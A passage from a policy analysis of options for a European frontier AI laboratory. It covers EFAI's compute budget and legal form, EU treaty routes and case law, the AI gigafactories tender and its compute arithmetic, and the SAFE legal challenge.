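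The way EFAI received the time would also matter. If it could book 100,000 chips at once, its yearly allowance would last 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. That might be enough for one large training run, but it would leave no time for the experiments researchers use to decide what to train. If EFAI instead received small amounts of time on machines in several countries, it could run many experiments but could not easily train a single large model, which needs chips with fast connections between them.

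A hundred million GPU-hours is still a serious research budget. Meta used about 31 million to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, its 2024 open model, so EFAI could do three such runs a year. But CFG estimates that the cost of developing frontier models grows 3.5-fold each year, which would make them about twelve times as expensive after two years. EFAI can plausibly test new ideas at a respectable scale, though on these figures it would need much more money or a partner to also build a frontier model from a successful idea.

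### The question of legal form

EFAI's legal form remains unclear. The launch descriptions of it as "non-profit" and "public-private" could fit an association or foundation under one country's law, or an international organisation.

The timetable makes national law the most likely choice. Seven parliaments could hardly ratify a new treaty between December 2026 and the second quarter of 2027. Even EuroHPC, which needed no ratification, took ten months from proposal to regulation. A non-profit under national law can open once its founders have signed its statutes and registered it.

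But such a body would lack a binding treaty, the part of the CERN model that Hoos and Irgens value most. Its founders would owe it only what they had promised in its statutes or in separate contracts, and a new government could decline to renew the promise. EFAI is an intergovernmental project, but so far it lacks the treaty that was supposed to be the advantage of such projects.

The coalition is also narrower than CFG recommended, since all seven founders are EU members and Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are missing. A body outside the Union's framework could admit those three on equal terms much more easily than EuroHPC can, and the founders could still invite them later.

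Some cooperation is smaller still. DW reported that the German research centre DFKI and its French counterpart Inria were about to sign an agreement for a joint AI centre, with offices in both countries. Two research institutes can set up such a centre without the Council or a new treaty, but they cannot raise the money for a frontier laboratory this way.

### Routes for a subset of member states

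Governments that want more than a national non-profit can act without all 27 member states in several other ways. Some of these fall under the EU treaties and bring in the Union's money or institutions, but they also give governments and institutions outside the group a say.

| Route | Who must agree | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplementary programme (Article 184 TFEU) | Parliament, Council and the participating states | The participating states, and the Union if it chooses |
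| Union participation in a programme of several states (Article 185 TFEU) | Parliament, Council and the states concerned | The states and the Union |
| Enhanced cooperation (Article 20 TEU) | At least nine states, the Commission, Parliament and Council | The participating states, apart from administrative costs, unless all 27 decide otherwise |
| Separate treaty | The signatory governments, and normally their parliaments | The signatories |

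A supplementary programme would be part of the Union's research policy, but only some member states would take part and pay. The Parliament and the Council would adopt the rules together, with the Council voting by qualified majority, and every participating state would also have to agree. The rules must cover the spread of knowledge and access for other member states. Governments have rarely used this article. The best example comes from Euratom, which has its own treaty. The Netherlands, France and a few other countries paid for research at the Petten nuclear reactor through Euratom supplementary programmes.

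Under Article 185, several states first set up a research programme of their own, and the Union then joins it. The article expressly allows the Union to take part in "the structures created for the execution of those programmes", which could include a laboratory. The Union's participation needs the agreement of the same institutions as a supplementary programme. The Union has used Article 185 for clinical trials in Africa, research on water and food around the Mediterranean, and metrology, the science of measurement. EURAMET, a non-profit association under German law, manages the metrology programme.

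This looks like the best route for EFAI if its founders want a lasting contribution from the EU budget. The Union could support their laboratory without owning it or making it an EU body. However, the existing examples mostly coordinate national research and award grants, so a large central laboratory would be a new use of the article.

Enhanced cooperation lets a group of states use the Union's institutions to adopt EU law that binds only them. It needs at least nine states, so EFAI's seven founders are two short. The Commission must propose it, the Parliament must consent and the Council must authorise it by a qualified majority. All member states vote on the authorisation, but only the participants vote after that. Other member states may join later if they meet the conditions.

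The Council may authorise enhanced cooperation only as a last resort, when the Union as a whole cannot reach the goal within a reasonable period. That would be hard to show for AI research, because every government voted for the gigafactory regulation in January 2026 and no proposal for a frontier laboratory has yet failed in the Council. The procedure would be useful mainly as a fallback if a proposal for a joint undertaking failed there.

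The remaining route is a separate treaty that gives tasks to EU institutions. The Court of Justice accepted this in *Pringle* (case C-370/12) in 2012. The countries that use the euro had agreed to create the European Stability Mechanism, a rescue fund for governments in financial trouble, by a treaty outside EU law. Thomas Pringle, a member of the Irish parliament, argued that Ireland could not lawfully join, partly because the treaty gave the Commission and the European Central Bank tasks that the EU treaties did not mention.

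The Court disagreed. Outside the Union's exclusive competences, member states may ask the institutions to coordinate a joint action or manage financial assistance, as long as the tasks do not change the essential character of the institutions' powers. The Commission could negotiate with a country that needed a loan, for example, because the decision to lend stayed with the fund. A treaty for an AI laboratory could similarly have the Commission manage contracts or check spending. Letting the Commission decide alone which models to release would be riskier.

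*Pringle* is an imperfect precedent for an AI laboratory. The Court also held that the euro countries did not have to use enhanced cooperation to set up their fund, because the EU treaties gave the Union no specific power to create one. The treaties do give the Union power over research, so an opponent could argue that a group of member states must use the EU procedures for an AI laboratory. This argument is probably weak, because Article 4(3) TFEU leaves the states free to exercise their own research powers, and EU countries belong to CERN and the European Space Agency without going through the Union. But a treaty that borrowed EU institutions would be more open to this challenge than one that left them out.

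All 27 governments had agreed in advance that the rescue fund could use the Commission and the central bank. The Court did not make their consent a condition, but lawyers disagree about whether it is needed. Governments that wanted to use the Commission would therefore be wise to ask the others first.

### Cooperation through subsidies

Nineteen member states chose a much looser form of cooperation in September 2026. They launched an Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI) on AI, which is to put more than €10 billion into European industrial technology, according to *Europe’s billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026). In an IPCEI, each government subsidises the companies or research organisations it chooses, and the participants link their projects across borders.

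EU law normally forbids subsidies that distort competition between member states. Article 107 TFEU allows an exception for important projects of common European interest, but each government must get the Commission's approval before it pays. The Commission checks, among other things, that the project serves more than one country and that the subsidy is no larger than necessary, but it does not direct the research. Each country pays from its own budget and keeps control of that money, so the project needs no common treasury.

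That explains how the project could attract 19 states and about ten times EFAI's initial funding. But a national ministry has little reason to send its subsidies to another country's laboratory, so an IPCEI tends to produce many linked projects in many places, whereas frontier training needs most of the chips and researchers under one management. The participating companies also normally pay part of the cost, so the headline sum may include private money. The IPCEI shows that governments will spend heavily on AI alongside one another, but it is weaker evidence that they would put the same sums into a common laboratory.

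A non-profit laboratory may not need this approval. State-aid rules apply to economic activity, and independent research that a public or non-profit body publishes widely usually falls outside them. EFAI would lose some of that protection if it sold its models or gave favoured companies early access below the market price.

### Delay, accountability and the states left out

Critics of the intergovernmental view object first that ratification could take too long. National parliaments must usually approve a treaty of this kind, and any of them can delay it. In 2026, an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up in AI, and negotiating and ratifying a treaty could easily take that long.

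Past treaties show that the delay can be shorter than critics fear. CERN's convention took effect about 15 months after it was signed, and the treaty on the euro rescue fund took under eight. Neither needed ratification by every signatory to take effect. Italy, Norway and Yugoslavia ratified the CERN convention only after it was in force. Work on the laboratory also began before then. A provisional council had been planning it since 1952, and builders broke ground near Geneva in May 1954. Governments could likewise start an AI project before a treaty is in force, by setting up a national non-profit and replacing it with a treaty organisation later.

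EFAI's history suggests that ratification is not the main cause of delay. Its sponsors missed their launch date by eight months, although they appear to have had no treaty to ratify. In February they were still deciding on funding, a site and a leader, and an EU body would have to settle the same things. CFG advised them to move away from decisions by consensus, citing earlier European ventures as a warning. A small group can still deadlock if each founder has a veto, so the laboratory's voting rules may affect its speed more than the number of members does.

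The worry about parliamentary control applies more to some of these routes than others. Under Articles 184 and 185, the European Parliament would have an equal say with the Council, whereas it is only consulted on a joint undertaking. A separate treaty would leave it out, but national parliaments would vote on ratification and then on the yearly contributions. An informal project with private funding may avoid control by both the European Parliament and national parliaments. If EFAI's founders contribute mostly time on existing computers, they may never have to ask a parliament for much new money, and the companies that supply most of the cash answer to their own shareholders. The founders could reduce the problem by voluntarily publishing EFAI's accounts and giving national auditors access to them.

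Smaller countries reasonably fear being excluded. EFAI includes four of the Union's five most populous members, all but Spain, and a successful laboratory would draw researchers from the countries left out. But Luxembourg is a founder, so size alone does not decide who gets in. Finland, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg also host EuroHPC supercomputers, and being able to offer computing time may have mattered more than population. If some of EFAI's computing time came from the Union's share of these machines, governments outside the group could fairly ask why their researchers had less access to them.

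Supporters of a small group can answer that some countries have to go first. CERN began with 12 members and has since roughly doubled in size. Admitting partners slowly would also help protect sensitive models, because every new member adds people who could leak or steal them. Visiting researchers at CERN take new skills home with them. The same practice would help smaller countries even before they joined, though it would be harder to follow in a laboratory that kept part of its work secret. The excluded states would have most influence if EFAI asked for EU research money under Article 185, because the Parliament and the Council could then require open publication, or places for researchers from all 27 countries, in return.

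## The view that the Union should fund computing power and leave models to companies

Others think the Union should help pay for computing centres that are too expensive for most European companies and universities, set conditions for using them, and let the users decide what to build. The AI gigafactories are the main example. On this view, the Union should not create a public laboratory that trains models, as both a joint undertaking and a coalition of governments would.

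The European Commission argues that a shortage of large-scale computing is a major bottleneck for training or running frontier models in Europe. It describes the gigafactories as "private-led", meaning that companies and investors build them while public money reduces the investment risk. It also hopes that large, predictable orders will encourage European companies to design AI processors.

This division of labour suits the Union's existing experience. EuroHPC has put 12 supercomputers into service and oversees 19 AI factories, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). It has never developed a model, whereas AI companies routinely choose designs and abandon failing training runs, and lose their own money when they are wrong. The Union would also avoid competing with European firms to sell models. But companies mostly build what customers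 will pay for, so this approach does less for the research on reliable AI that the Centre for Future Generations wants a public laboratory to do.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) supports part of this view, but starts from the premise that guaranteed access to frontier AI is crucial for Europe. Europe could develop its own models or secure access to foreign ones. The strategy covers both but concentrates on foreign models because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. A group of experts wrote the paper in a personal capacity between May and September 2026. Industry experts commented on drafts but had no vote or veto, which makes it harder to dismiss this preference as lobbying.

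That is a reason not to make a European frontier laboratory the priority, but it does not by itself justify gigafactories. A European computing centre can run a closed American model only if the model's owner agrees to supply it, and the American government might forbid that. Even with gigafactories, Europe would need reliable agreements with the owners of closed models, or good open models.

Companies that hope to build the centres support the programme. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports a joint bid by Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Verda and Nscale, and the energy-storage manufacturer Skeleton. Nokia's Mikko Hautala said Europe's AI ambitions "depend on infrastructure it can trust". None of the five develops frontier models, so their bid is evidence that companies want to build and rent out computing power, but not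 that anyone in Europe will use it to train such a model. Some investors are more hesitant. Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors were watching Portugal's bid for a site at Sines but worried about bureaucracy (The Portugal Brief, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*, 2026).

### From InvestAI to the call for tenders

In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion of investment in AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. The Commission then asked informally who might want to build one and received 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states. The proposals were not binding, so they are better evidence of interest than of money ready to invest. The Union has since raised the planned number of sites from five to seven, which Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*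 attributes to this strong response.

In draft slides from 2025, EuroHPC JU planned to open the official call in the last quarter of that year. It opened the call on 30 July 2026, six months after the Council changed EuroHPC's regulation to allow it. The deadline was 12 November. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived and that the new deadline was 3 December. The lack of bids was probably less serious than it sounds, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and companies seldom submit bids of this size early.

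EuroHPC then extended the deadline for the smaller type of site again, to 4 February 2027, to give governments time to finish their national budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). For technical reasons, existing bidders had to resubmit their bids. The deadline for the larger sites stayed at 3 December. EuroHPC has not yet named any winners. It had planned to choose them in early 2027 and wants the sites to open within 18 months of selection. On that schedule, the first would open by about mid-2028, more than three years after von der Leyen's announcement.

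### How a consortium wins a site

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets minimum requirements for two sizes of gigafactory. Each site opens with fewer chips and expands later if the next long-term EU budget provides the money.

| | Medium site | Large site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sites planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
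| Minimum power for computing after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |

The chip numbers are expressed in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a processor from 2022, so a consortium that installs newer, faster processors can reach the minimum with far fewer of them.

In the first step of the selection, each member state that wants public money for a site on its territory must commit its own share. Eighteen have signed a joint procurement agreement with EuroHPC, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. Companies, investors and public bodies then form a consortium or set up a new company together. They appoint a coordinator, which must be incorporated in the Union and effectively controlled by EU entities or citizens. They also name an organisation to host and operate the site, and this organisation must be established in a member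 state.

The consortium's bid must describe the opening phase in full and include a credible plan for expansion. Independent experts and a financial institution help EuroHPC assess each bid's technical quality, finances and likely effect on European AI. EuroHPC also compares the prices bidders would charge for computing time, adjusted for the speed of their chips. The governing board approves a ranking, and EuroHPC offers contracts from the top of the list until the EU money runs out.

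The winning consortium has up to 18 months to build the first phase and pass a technical audit. Public payments then begin and continue for five years. The consortium has up to a year to complete the expansion once money for it becomes available.

The Council of the European Union included experience of setting up similar large facilities in the regulation's selection criteria, but not experience of training AI models. That makes sense for a programme that supplies computing power, although it means a consortium can win without having anyone who could build a frontier model.

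### What the Union buys

The regulation allows EuroHPC either to own part of the equipment or to buy computing time in advance. EuroHPC chose to buy time, as the digital-policy think tank Open Future points out in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), so the Union will own none of the chips. It will be a "strategic anchor customer", whose guaranteed payments should make it easier for the consortium to raise private money. Buying time protects the Union from the rapid fall in the value of AI chips, but leaves it with no equipment when the contract ends.

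If the Union pays its maximum of 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment and the participating states match it, public purchases would equal about a third of that cost, close to the 35% that EuroHPC considered in its 2025 slides. But the public will probably get much less than a third of the computing time, because the hourly price also has to cover electricity, staff, buildings and profit.

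A rough calculation gives an idea of the amount. The Union has committed about €1 billion to the opening phase of all seven sites. Suppose an hour on one H100-equivalent chip costs €2, which is near the lower end of rental prices in 2025. Over five years, the Union could then buy:

€1,000,000,000 ÷ €2 ÷ 5 years = 100,000,000 chip-hours a year

That is the same as EFAI's yearly allowance, or about 11,400 chips in constant use. The seven sites must open with at least 220,000 chips in total, so the Union would have about 5% of their capacity. The participating states would have another 5% if they paid only the required minimum. Both shares would be smaller if managed services made the hours more expensive.

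The Union's computing time is open to users in the member states and in countries associated with certain EU programmes. Public bodies can use it for free, and so can small and fast-growing companies working on their own innovations. Larger companies get free time mainly for EU-funded research. The board must reserve capacity for EU-funded research projects and can write separate rules for strategically important or security-related projects.

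Initially, 40% of the publicly purchased time at large sites and 50% at medium ones is for ready-made AI services, such as giving a public office or small company access to an existing model, rather than for developing models. These models may be open or commercial, and the tender's description of the services does not require them to be European. The remaining time is for platforms on which researchers and companies can build, train and adapt models. The public buyers can change the proportions in later contracts.

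### Foreign suppliers

The programme has no general ban on foreign technology, but the regulation requires EuroHPC to restrict or exclude participants from outside its member countries if they would endanger the Union's strategic interests or security. Suppliers must meet the same conditions. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) describes this as excluding "high-risk vendors", but the regulation does not use that phrase or name any company or country to exclude.

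The call is fairly open in practice. Companies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and India can take part, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026). A technology supplier can also join a consortium, subject to safeguards against conflicts of interest.

The most important component, the chips, will still come from abroad. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) noted when the call opened that they remained American. Bidders must plan to run each site on European-controlled software within four years of its opening. They may also propose European processors, but Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories* notes that the tender does not require a later switch to them.

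### What the Union can direct

Under this design, the Union has a say over access to the machines but very little over the research. It decides who gets its computing time and on what terms, and it can veto a few major decisions together with the states that pay for a site. The consortium must screen every end user, including the customers of any cloud company that rents part of the site.

The Union cannot tell a company what model to train or make two developers combine their teams. Training a model at a gigafactory does not in itself give the Union a claim to it. The Union has somewhat more influence through EuroHPC's competition for open frontier models, but it still depends on someone proposing a good project, and the regulation does not give it ownership of the result.

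The Union also has no firm right to use a large block of chips at once. If a public buyer needs one to train a large model, the consortium must provide it only "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible". If the site were full of paying customers, the consortium could make a European research team wait without breaking its contract.

Supporters of this approach see most of these limits as deliberate, since they keep the Commission out of technical decisions that companies can make better. But Open Future argues that even paying for computing power is not neutral. By building very large centres before the demand exists, the Union encourages European developers to work on AI that needs such centres. It thus influences the direction of research without employing anyone responsible for choosing that direction.

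### The companies' side of the plan

The plan depends on companies to build models and to buy what others develop. On 2 December 2026, eight large European companies pledged to work together on AI projects, under an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten. Macron said Europeans had "no other choice" but to speed up, Hürriyet Daily News reported. According to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit* (2026), the signatories include Mistral, Airbus and BMW, and their projects could generate up to €150 billion a year.

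That figure is an estimate of what the projects might bring in, so it cannot be compared with the sums that governments have promised for computing centres. The pledge could matter more as a source of demand. Airbus and BMW do not develop general-purpose models, but they could become large customers for a company that does. Long contracts with them would make it easier for European developers to rent space in a gigafactory. A general promise to cooperate does much less to help those developers borrow.

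### Whether foreign firms would benefit most

Computing power is useful to anyone who can pay for it, and the companies that need the most are American. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 European AI entrepreneurs, raised this problem in a March 2026 letter to EuroHPC and the Commission, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*. The Forum supported the gigafactories but asked EuroHPC to reject any consortium in which a large non-European cloud company had a dominant or controlling position. It also asked EuroHPC to reserve capacity for European users and to admit others only with prior approval, where this clearly served European interests. The Forum warned that Europe would otherwise have "invested billions in reinforcing the very dependencies it set out to overcome".

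The call that followed in July only partly meets these demands. The coordinator must be under European control, which should stop an American cloud company from leading a consortium. But foreign cloud companies may be major customers, and the services they sell from a gigafactory may be exempt from the programme's general rules on European control. Foreign users need prior approval only if their access might endanger the Union's interests. The Forum had also warned that governments with fixed budgets would struggle to commit money in time, and EuroHPC gave much the same reason in November for extending the deadline.

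Open Future thinks foreign customers are likely to be important. It cites a Commission impact assessment, which found that data-centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because such contracts bring a faster return. A gigafactory's owners would have the same incentive, since they have to find customers for most of the site's capacity.

If European demand is too low at first, a site may need foreign customers to open at all, and European researchers and small companies would still receive their free share. Bidders that start with a few large customers must also show how they will attract more European ones over time. But AI chips age quickly, so if an American company rented most of a site for its first five years, much of the original equipment would be out of date by the time European users got the space.

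A shortage of European developers would make this more likely. Mistral, the best known of them, announced its own computing centre near Paris in 2025, so it may not need much space in a gigafactory. The programme would probably help smaller developers more, but few of them could use tens of thousands of chips at once. A public laboratory would solve that problem by being a large European customer. This is one reason to see the gigafactories as a possible foundation for such a laboratory rather than an alternative to it.

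### Whether seven sites are too many

Reddel and Pataki wanted 200,000 superchips on at most five sites. These would contain 400,000 AI processors, each more than twice as fast as an H100. The seven gigafactories would have the equivalent of at least 600,000 H100s after their expansion, which is less computing power spread over more sites. Individual sites would also be small by American standards. A large gigafactory must have at least 150 megawatts for computing, while OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was designed for about 1,200 megawatts in total.

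The tender does limit how thinly a consortium can spread its chips. Even if its gigafactory has several locations, at least one must have 75,000 chips after expansion, and there is no upper limit. Companies can also train a model across more than one data centre, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023, but Google controlled all the machines and the connections between them. Competing European consortia would first have to agree on prices and schedules, and they might have different types of chips.

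Dividing each site among many customers may be a bigger obstacle than the distance between sites. Suppose a developer wanted to use ten times as much computing as Meta needed for the largest version of Llama 3.1, or about 310 million H100-hours. With a large gigafactory's 100,000 chips to itself, it could finish in a little over four months:

310,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 3,100 hours, or about 129 days

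On the most optimistic reading, the Union would have 17% of the site's computing time, and the same run would use all of that share for more than two years. One gigafactory could therefore support a serious training run only if a developer rented most of the site or the consortium agreed to give the run priority over other customers.

The number of sites also has a political explanation. A host government pays for its gigafactory and can expect jobs and computing time in return, so concentrating the money would mean asking some governments to pay for a centre in another country. The tender already allows this in a small way, because several states can share the public contribution to one site and states without a gigafactory can buy time elsewhere. Seven sites may work well for universities and small companies that need modest amounts of computing, but a frontier developer would be better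 off with one very large site, even if that left six governments without one.

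## How far the treaty powers reach

The EU would need a legal basis in the treaties to create a very large computing site or a laboratory to use it, and no single article clearly covers everything such a project might do. An EU laboratory might begin with basic research, then build a computing centre, train a large general-purpose model, sell access to it and finally supply it to governments and armed forces. The EU's authority is strong for the research and the computing centre, and reasonably good for training the model. It becomes doubtful once the laboratory depends on sales, and defence work depends heavily on what the member states allow.

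### How the Court chooses between articles

The Court of Justice has long held that the institutions must choose the treaty article for an act based on objective factors that judges can review, above all the act's aim and content. They cannot simply pick the article with the most convenient procedure. If an act has one main purpose and an incidental one, it needs only the article that fits the main purpose. An act with two inseparable purposes of equal weight may rest on two articles if their procedures are compatible.

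For a laboratory that both did research and sold models, this test could decide how much say the Parliament had. In a 2008 case about guarantees for loans by the European Investment Bank (C-155/07), the Council had based its decision on an article that only required it to consult the Parliament. The Court annulled the decision because it also needed a second article, which gave the Parliament an equal say. But the Court let the guarantees continue for up to a year while the institutions adopted a replacement.

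The Court of Justice judges each act's legal basis by that act's own aim and content, so the legal basis of a similar act does not determine which one the Court will accept. The unanimous vote for the gigafactory regulation would therefore not bind the Court in a case about a laboratory. Governments and EU institutions normally have two months to seek an act's annulment. That period has passed for the gigafactory regulation, although a national court could still ask the Court whether it is valid. A new regulation founding a laboratory would start a new two-month period.

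Earlier acts are still useful as evidence of what the institutions' own lawyers consider defensible.

| Act | Treaty articles | Parliament's part in adopting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gigafactory regulation (2026) | 187 and 188 (research) | Consulted |
| Chips Act (2023) and its proposed successor | 173(3) (industry) and 114 (internal market) | Equal to the Council |
| Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed 2026) | 173(3) and 114 | Equal to the Council |
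| European Defence Fund (2021) | 173(3) (industry); 182(4), 183 and 188 (research) | Equal to the Council |
| SAFE defence loans (2025) | 122 (emergencies) | None |

The proposed European Competitiveness Fund would also need more than one treaty article as its legal basis. Its full name, cited in the European Commission's 2026 proposal for a second Chips Act, mentions a specific programme for defence research. The regulation establishing the fund would also repeal the regulations behind the European Defence Fund and the Digital Europe Programme. Only the research title of the TFEU provides for "specific programmes" of this kind, while the industry article is the natural basis for much of the rest.

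### Basic research and the computing centre

The research title runs from Article 179 to Article 190. Under Article 179, the Union aims to strengthen its scientific and technological bases and make its industry more competitive. Article 180 lists what it may do: run programmes of research, technological development and demonstration, cooperate with other countries, spread the results, and support the training and movement of researchers. These activities are meant to complement those of the member states, and under Article 181 the Union and the states are to coordinate them.

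The Union spends most of its research money under Article 182. The Parliament and the Council together adopt a multi-year framework programme, currently Horizon Europe, which sets priorities and a maximum budget. The Council then adopts more detailed specific programmes after consulting the Parliament. Article 183 covers the rules on who may take part and how results are shared. The same treaty title also contains the articles on joint undertakings and on programmes involving only some member states.

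Basic research on AI clearly falls within these powers. The Union can also employ the scientists itself, as it does at the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The gigafactory regulation is the obvious precedent for the computing centre, though its legal reasoning is thin. In its *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025), the European Commission covered the legal basis in one sentence, which names Articles 187 and 188. It did not have to explain why a centre that mostly serves paying customers is necessary for a research programme. The Commission said more about subsidiarity, arguing that common action would avoid duplication and that the investments were too large for states acting separately. It did no impact assessment, partly because EuroHPC already had a mandate for AI.

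EuroHPC's funding shows how broadly the treaty's research article is already used. According to the Council of the European Union, the Union's maximum contribution is now about €4.12 billion, of which Horizon Europe provides €1.66 billion. The remaining 60% comes from the Digital Europe Programme and the Connecting Europe Facility, which rest on other parts of the treaty, including those on industry and trans-European networks. A body founded for research can therefore spend a large amount of money from industrial and infrastructure programmes, and the Court has not ruled against this so far.

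The treaty's research title does not help much with building permits or connections to the electricity grid. The Commission has turned instead to Article 114, which lets the Parliament and the Council harmonise national laws to improve the internal market. The Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed in June 2026, would require member states that are adding data-centre capacity to designate zones with simpler permit procedures. The Commission argues that divergent national rules on permits and sustainability distort the market. Harmonising those rules could make a European laboratory's data centre quicker to build, but Article 114 would not fund it.

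### Whether training a model is research

Training a frontier model is much like running a large experiment. Developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do, and a public laboratory would also study how to make it reliable. Under the OECD's Frascati Manual, which governments use for their research statistics, the criteria for research and development include novelty and an uncertain outcome. A first training run with a new method would meet both conditions, while routine retraining on more recent data probably would not.

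Under EU state-aid law, "experimental development" can include a commercially usable prototype if the prototype has to be the final product and is too expensive to make only for a demonstration. A frontier model that costs billions of euros to train fits this description well. The definition does not govern the treaty's research title, but it makes it harder to argue that work stops being research as soon as its result has commercial value.

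The gigafactory regulation supports the same reading because it lists enabling foundation model development among the activities of EuroHPC, a body founded for research. It is only a partial precedent, since EuroHPC does not train models itself.

The Commission has been less consistent about frontier AI than this precedent suggests. Its Cloud and AI Development Act would let it recognise "frontier AI priority projects", which could receive publicly supported computing time. The relevant chapter aims to support research and innovation, but the Commission based the act on the industry and internal-market articles rather than the research title. It described computing capacity and advanced AI mainly as matters of industrial competitiveness. An opponent of a research laboratory could quote this reasoning. The laboratory's supporters could answer that an act about data-centre permits, cloud services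 and public purchasing has a different main purpose.

Research status would also affect which data the laboratory could use. Under the Union's 2019 copyright directive, research organisations may copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them, even if the owners object. Commercial developers must respect such objections. To the extent that this exception covers model training, it would give a public laboratory an advantage. But an organisation does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results. A laboratory that gave a controlling industrial partner first use of its models could therefore lose the exception.

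Training a new frontier model probably counts as research and technological development under the treaty. The case is strongest if the laboratory tries new methods, publishes what it safely can and does not promise the finished model to one company.

### Selling access

A project that makes sales can still fall under the research title. Horizon Europe, which is based partly on the industry article, already buys shares in start-ups through the European Innovation Council's investment fund. If a laboratory sold some access to recover its costs, the Court could treat the sales as incidental to the research.

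A business plan built on revenue would be much harder to defend. Article 180 covers spreading and making the best use of research results, which allows licensing but hardly describes a permanent supplier of AI services. The Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction, generally exempting research and development until a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. If most of the laboratory's chips served paying customers, the laboratory would look in substance like a company, whatever the preamble to its founding regulation said about science.

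The Union has usually added the industry article, Article 173(3), to a programme's legal basis when the programme moves from research towards products. The European Defence Fund, which pays for both research and the development of defence equipment, combines the research title with Article 173(3). The European Commission's proposal for a second Chips Act uses Article 173(3) for work meant to close the gap between research and industrial use. A laboratory would be doing very similar work if it turned an experimental model into a service.

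Article 173(3) lets the Parliament and the Council adopt measures that support what member states do to make industry competitive. These measures may not harmonise national laws or distort competition. Grants open to many companies fit fairly easily within these limits, but a single public supplier that used tax money to undercut Mistral would not.

The semiconductor programme offers a way round this. In 2023 the Parliament and the Council adopted the Chips Act under the treaty articles on industry and the internal market, and the Council separately gave the research part to a joint undertaking based on Article 187. An AI project could be divided the same way, with a joint undertaking to train the models and a second act to help European companies license and sell them on equal terms. The Parliament would have an equal say with the Council over the commercial part. But the laboratory would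 lose direct control of its customers, and probably some of the income that its supporters expected to share among the members.

Article 114, on the internal market, could not be the sole legal basis for the commercial part. In 2000 the Court annulled a directive on tobacco advertising (C-376/98) because the article does not give the Union a general power to regulate the market. In 2006 it accepted the article as a basis for the EU's cybersecurity agency (C-217/04), whose tasks were closely linked to laws the Union had already harmonised. A body that tested AI models to help apply the AI Act might qualify on similar grounds, but one that trained and sold them would not bring national laws closer together.

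That leaves Article 352 of the treaty, which applies when the Union needs to act to reach one of its objectives and no other article gives it the power. The Council must agree unanimously, the Parliament must consent, and German law requires the German parliament to approve before Germany's minister may vote in favour. The Union cannot use the article to get round a ban on harmonisation or to pursue the common foreign and security policy.

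Article 352 would matter if the Union wanted to create a new kind of European public company. The Court held in 2006 (C-436/03) that the Union had rightly used the residual article, now Article 352, rather than the internal-market article to create a European form of cooperative, because the new form left national company laws unchanged. For an AI laboratory, using Article 352 would give every government a veto and bring little benefit, because the partners could sell models through an ordinary company under French or German law.

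### The emergency article and the SAFE case

Article 122 looks attractive for an urgent project because it lets the Council act by qualified majority without the Parliament. Its first paragraph allows measures appropriate to the economic situation, especially if certain products become very hard to obtain. The second allows financial help for a member state in serious difficulty because of a natural disaster or an exceptional event beyond its control. The Union used an instrument based on this article to help pay for its advance purchases of Covid-19 vaccines.

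The Court must now consider how far the article extends. In May 2025 the Council used it to create Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which offers member states up to €150 billion in loans, mainly for joint purchases of defence equipment. The Parliament's legal affairs committee voted 20 to none, with three abstentions, to recommend going to court, according to Eunews. The Parliament sued the Council in August 2025 but asked for the SAFE regulation's effects to continue, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*.

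The Council of the EU's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025) summarises the Parliament's two arguments in Case C-560/25. The Parliament argues that SAFE's aim and content belong to industrial policy for defence, so the Council should have used Article 173 and given the Parliament an equal say. It also argues that the Council did not properly explain its choice of legal basis.

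Verfassungsblog's *Moving towards a SAFE Defense Policy in Europe* (2025) sets out the wider case against the Council. An "exceptional occurrence" should be sudden and to some extent unforeseen, but several American administrations had been warning Europeans for years that they would have to spend more on defence. The Parliament had also passed earlier laws on ammunition and joint procurement quickly, so the ordinary procedure need not have caused much delay. Although the treaty article refers to solidarity, SAFE does not distribute loans according to economic need, and only limits the three largest borrowers to a combined 60% of the total.

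The regulation's wording also supports the Parliament's case. One of SAFE's stated aims is to speed up the defence industry's adjustment to structural changes, and Article 173 uses almost the same words for industrial policy. But SAFE lends to governments, and the second paragraph of Article 122 provides for financial help to governments. Chieze, in *The European Parliament’s Challenge to SAFE*, accepts that the scheme resembles industrial policy but expects the Court to uphold it. Chieze may well be right, since judges tend to give the institutions some discretion when they assess an economic emergency.

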